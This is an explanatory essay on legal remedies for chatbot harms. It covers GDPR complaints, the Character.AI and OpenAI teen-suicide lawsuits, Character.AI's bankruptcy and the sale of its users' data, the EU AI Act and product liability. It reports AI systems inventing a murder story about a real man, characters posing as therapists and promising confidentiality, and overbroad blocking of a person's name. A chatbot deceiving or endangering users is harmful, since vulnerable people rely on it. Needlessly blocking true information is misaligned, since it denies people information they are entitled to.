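Under data protection law, a person can complain about a false answer without proving a loss. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely said he had murdered two of his sons, and included true details such as his home town. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, citing the requirement in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that personal data be accurate. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model,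 and to fine the company.

By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story, so the correction came from a product update rather than a regulator. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. In an earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's wrong date of birth, OpenAI had replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by filtering out everything about that person. A regulator's order to follow the law may not be enough if the company doesn't know how to correct one fact inside a model.

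### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She also sued Google and the app's two founders. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming deeply attached to one of the app's characters. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*.

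*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes Character Technologies' defence. The company compared the case to failed lawsuits over films and video games, and argued that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. It also argued that product liability law does not cover services or ideas. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to classify its output as protected speech.

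Google also remained a defendant. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge thought Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology and essential infrastructure to the app. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app caused the death.

In January 2026, about 15 months after Garcia sued, the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, and the case never went to trial. Dupré (2026) notes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several similar lawsuits at the time. In 2025, the company had already stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

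Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They rely mainly on strict product liability, which can make even a careful company liable for a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents call ChatGPT defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI denies causing the death. It argues that Adam broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. About a month after the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls.

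The Raine case is still pending. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a judge grouped it with 12 other lawsuits so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December.

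State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. These lawsuits make misleading safety publications legally risky, which gives companies a reason to be accurate or to publish less.

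### When the company fails

A court award is worth little if the company cannot pay it. On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. It asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would get the app without the company's old debts, and people with claims would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. Bankruptcy also generally pauses lawsuits against the company, but not those against other defendants.

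Character.ai announced the results of its auction on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC bid more than $32 million for the app, its models and its brand. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's technology. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

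In a hypothetical case, a bankrupt company raises $50 million, of which $20 million goes to lawyers, secured lenders and others whom the law puts first. If the remaining creditors are owed $300 million, they get ten cents on the dollar, and a family with a $5 million award receives $500,000. A family that had settled for only $1 million and been paid long before the bankruptcy would have received twice as much.

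This is why it mattered that Garcia could also sue Google. A solvent company that helped build a product can still pay after the company that sold it has failed. Compulsory insurance would serve the same purpose where no wealthy partner was involved.

Users who had not sued also had a stake in the sale, because the buyer would get their conversations. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) describes a letter to the judge from the Consumer Federation of America, whose tests had found characters posing as therapists and promising confidentiality. The states objecting to the sale count more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to children. They argue that the company promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

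Two days after the bankruptcy filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) lists some of them, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as doctors or therapists, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to. The company's draft sale contract included none of the nine, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale.

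The states' intervention seems to have had some effect. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that after they warned about the data, the court ordered an independent privacy expert to review it before any sale. Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. The final deal excludes the accounts of users under 18, probably because of the states' objections.

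This protection is incomplete. The states suspect that many children's accounts are recorded as adults' accounts, and these misrecorded accounts would go to the buyer. The buyer also gets the models, which may have learned from children's conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company had the right to use the data the models were trained on.

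However, stopping the transfer of all accounts would hurt other users. The company says the data moves with the app so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. Someone with a long-standing AI companion might consider losing it worse than a change of owner.

The states also worry that a new owner could reverse the company's earlier limits on minors after the bankruptcy, since the company adopted them voluntarily. A court order or public settlement that bound future owners would have been more durable, though a bankruptcy court might still have had to decide whether it applied after the sale.

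### Complaints and explanations under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people two rights they can use without a lawsuit. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products, even if they have not been harmed. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision made with the help of certain high-risk AI systems.

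Article 85, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work, but not to give complainants a decision or compensation. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants about the progress or outcome of their complaint within three months, and they can go to court if it does not. An Article 85 complaint is closer to a tip-off, though it may still lead to an investigation if many people report the same fault.

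Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person affected believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must involve a system that the Act classes as high-risk because of its use, such as in hiring, education, credit scoring or public benefits. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it does not have to reconsider the decision.

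Article 86 has the same start date as Article 85, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules for these high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. The postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so people may struggle to rely on Article 86 before then.

Articles 85 and 86 of the EU AI Act offer little help to someone whose chatbot account a company has closed by mistake. Closing an account is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 86 would not normally apply. The user could complain under Article 85 only if the company had broken a rule in the Act, which has no general rule against wrongful bans. The two articles are more useful to a job applicant rejected with the help of AI.

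### Software as a product in EU law

The new EU Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. The new directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

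Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or private data. It does not include purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover an airfare. Holmen could not have claimed for the false story unless it had caused a medically recognised injury.

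Three of the directive's provisions address problems in the American cases:

- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- A court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.
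- Companies cannot exclude this liability through disclaimers in their terms of use. If the liable company is insolvent, a member state may compensate victims through a special scheme, though it does not have to create one.

European courts will have to settle a question similar to the dispute in Garcia's case. The directive's introductory text treats software as a product but not information, such as the contents of e-books. A company could argue that a harmful answer is information. A claimant would reply that the defect was in the design that produced the answer, such as a safeguard that weakened during long conversations.

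### Whether liability improves safeguards

Economists argue that if a company must pay for the harm its product causes, it will spend money on safeguards as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents, which voluntary transparency reports cannot do. If the economists are right, products should become safer after people sue.

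| Case | Time | Result | Change in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | 15 months from booking to decision | C$812.02 for Moffatt | Airline had noted the fault a year earlier |
| Walters v. OpenAI | About two years | OpenAI won | None ordered |
| noyb's complaint for Holmen | Filed seven months after the false answer | Story gone before any ruling | ChatGPT gained web search |
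| Garcia v. Character Technologies | About 15 months | Confidential settlement | Minors lost open-ended chat before the settlement |
| Raine v. OpenAI | More than 15 months so far | Pending | Parental controls about a month after filing |

No court ordered any of these changes. In the two cases about teenagers, the companies acted after the families sued but long before a trial. The lawsuits probably contributed, because they brought publicity and the prospect of large damages. But parents, journalists and lawmakers were pressing for the same changes, so the cases cannot show how much difference liability made. They also do not show whether the new controls prevented any harm.

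Cost limits which harms reach a court. Moffatt's tribunal fees were C$125, which a person could reasonably risk to recover an airfare. A lawsuit over a chatbot's design needs expert witnesses and years of lawyers' time. American lawyers often take such cases for a share of the award, which works for a claim over a death but not for one over a wrongly closed account with a month's subscription on it. Small claims tribunals or collective lawsuits would better suit users with such small losses.

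Courts can act quickly when someone is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because her former partner had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). Decisions about compensation take much longer, and the product may have been withdrawn by then. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs in San Francisco, says its claims there concern the design of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in February 2026. A ruling could still influence the next model if it addressed a general practice, such as how a company tests long conversations.

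Causation is especially hard to prove when a person had other problems or when someone else committed the violence. OpenAI makes the second point in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Statistics may not help an individual family win a claim. If 100 of a chatbot's users would suffer a serious injury in any case, and a design flaw raises the number to 150, the flaw caused a third of the injuries, but nobody knows which ones. If courts require proof that the flaw *more likely than not* caused a particular injury, and have only these figures, all 150 people lose. If the flaw had raised the number to 250, it would have caused 60% of the injuries, and all 250 people could win, including the 100 it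 had not harmed. Saved conversations can help identify which injuries the flaw caused, and this is one reason the rules on disclosing evidence matter.

Confidential settlements give families money sooner and spare them a trial, and a family has no duty to keep litigating for the public's benefit. But other users don't learn what the company knew or whether it promised to change anything. Garcia's case produced a public ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product, though other courts do not have to follow it. Courts or legislators could let the parties keep the settlement amount private but require them to publish any promised safety changes.

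Liability can also make safeguards too strict, because people harmed when a safeguard misses a danger can sue, while people it wrongly blocks usually have no claim worth bringing. After Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue over ChatGPT's false claim that he had been in prison, users found that ChatGPT would no longer print his name. This stopped the false claim but also blocked true information about him and anyone else with the same name.

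The earlier hypothetical detector shows how this can distort a company's choice. Its stricter setting caught 40 more dangerous accounts but flagged 14,985 more innocent ones. Suppose the company blocks every flagged account and is liable for the $50,000 of harm done by each dangerous account it misses. The stricter setting then saves it $2 million. If each wrongful block costs the company $20 in lost business, it loses only about $300,000, so it will choose the stricter setting. But if each wrongful block costs the user $200, users lose about $3 million, more than the $2 million of harm the blocks prevent.

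Removing liability would leave the victims of the 40 missed accounts without compensation. A better remedy is to make the company pay for both kinds of error. If it owed every wrongly blocked user $150, the stricter setting would cost it about $2.5 million, so the company would keep the looser one. But it would also have a new reason to reject valid appeals, so someone outside the company would have to decide which users had been wrongly blocked.
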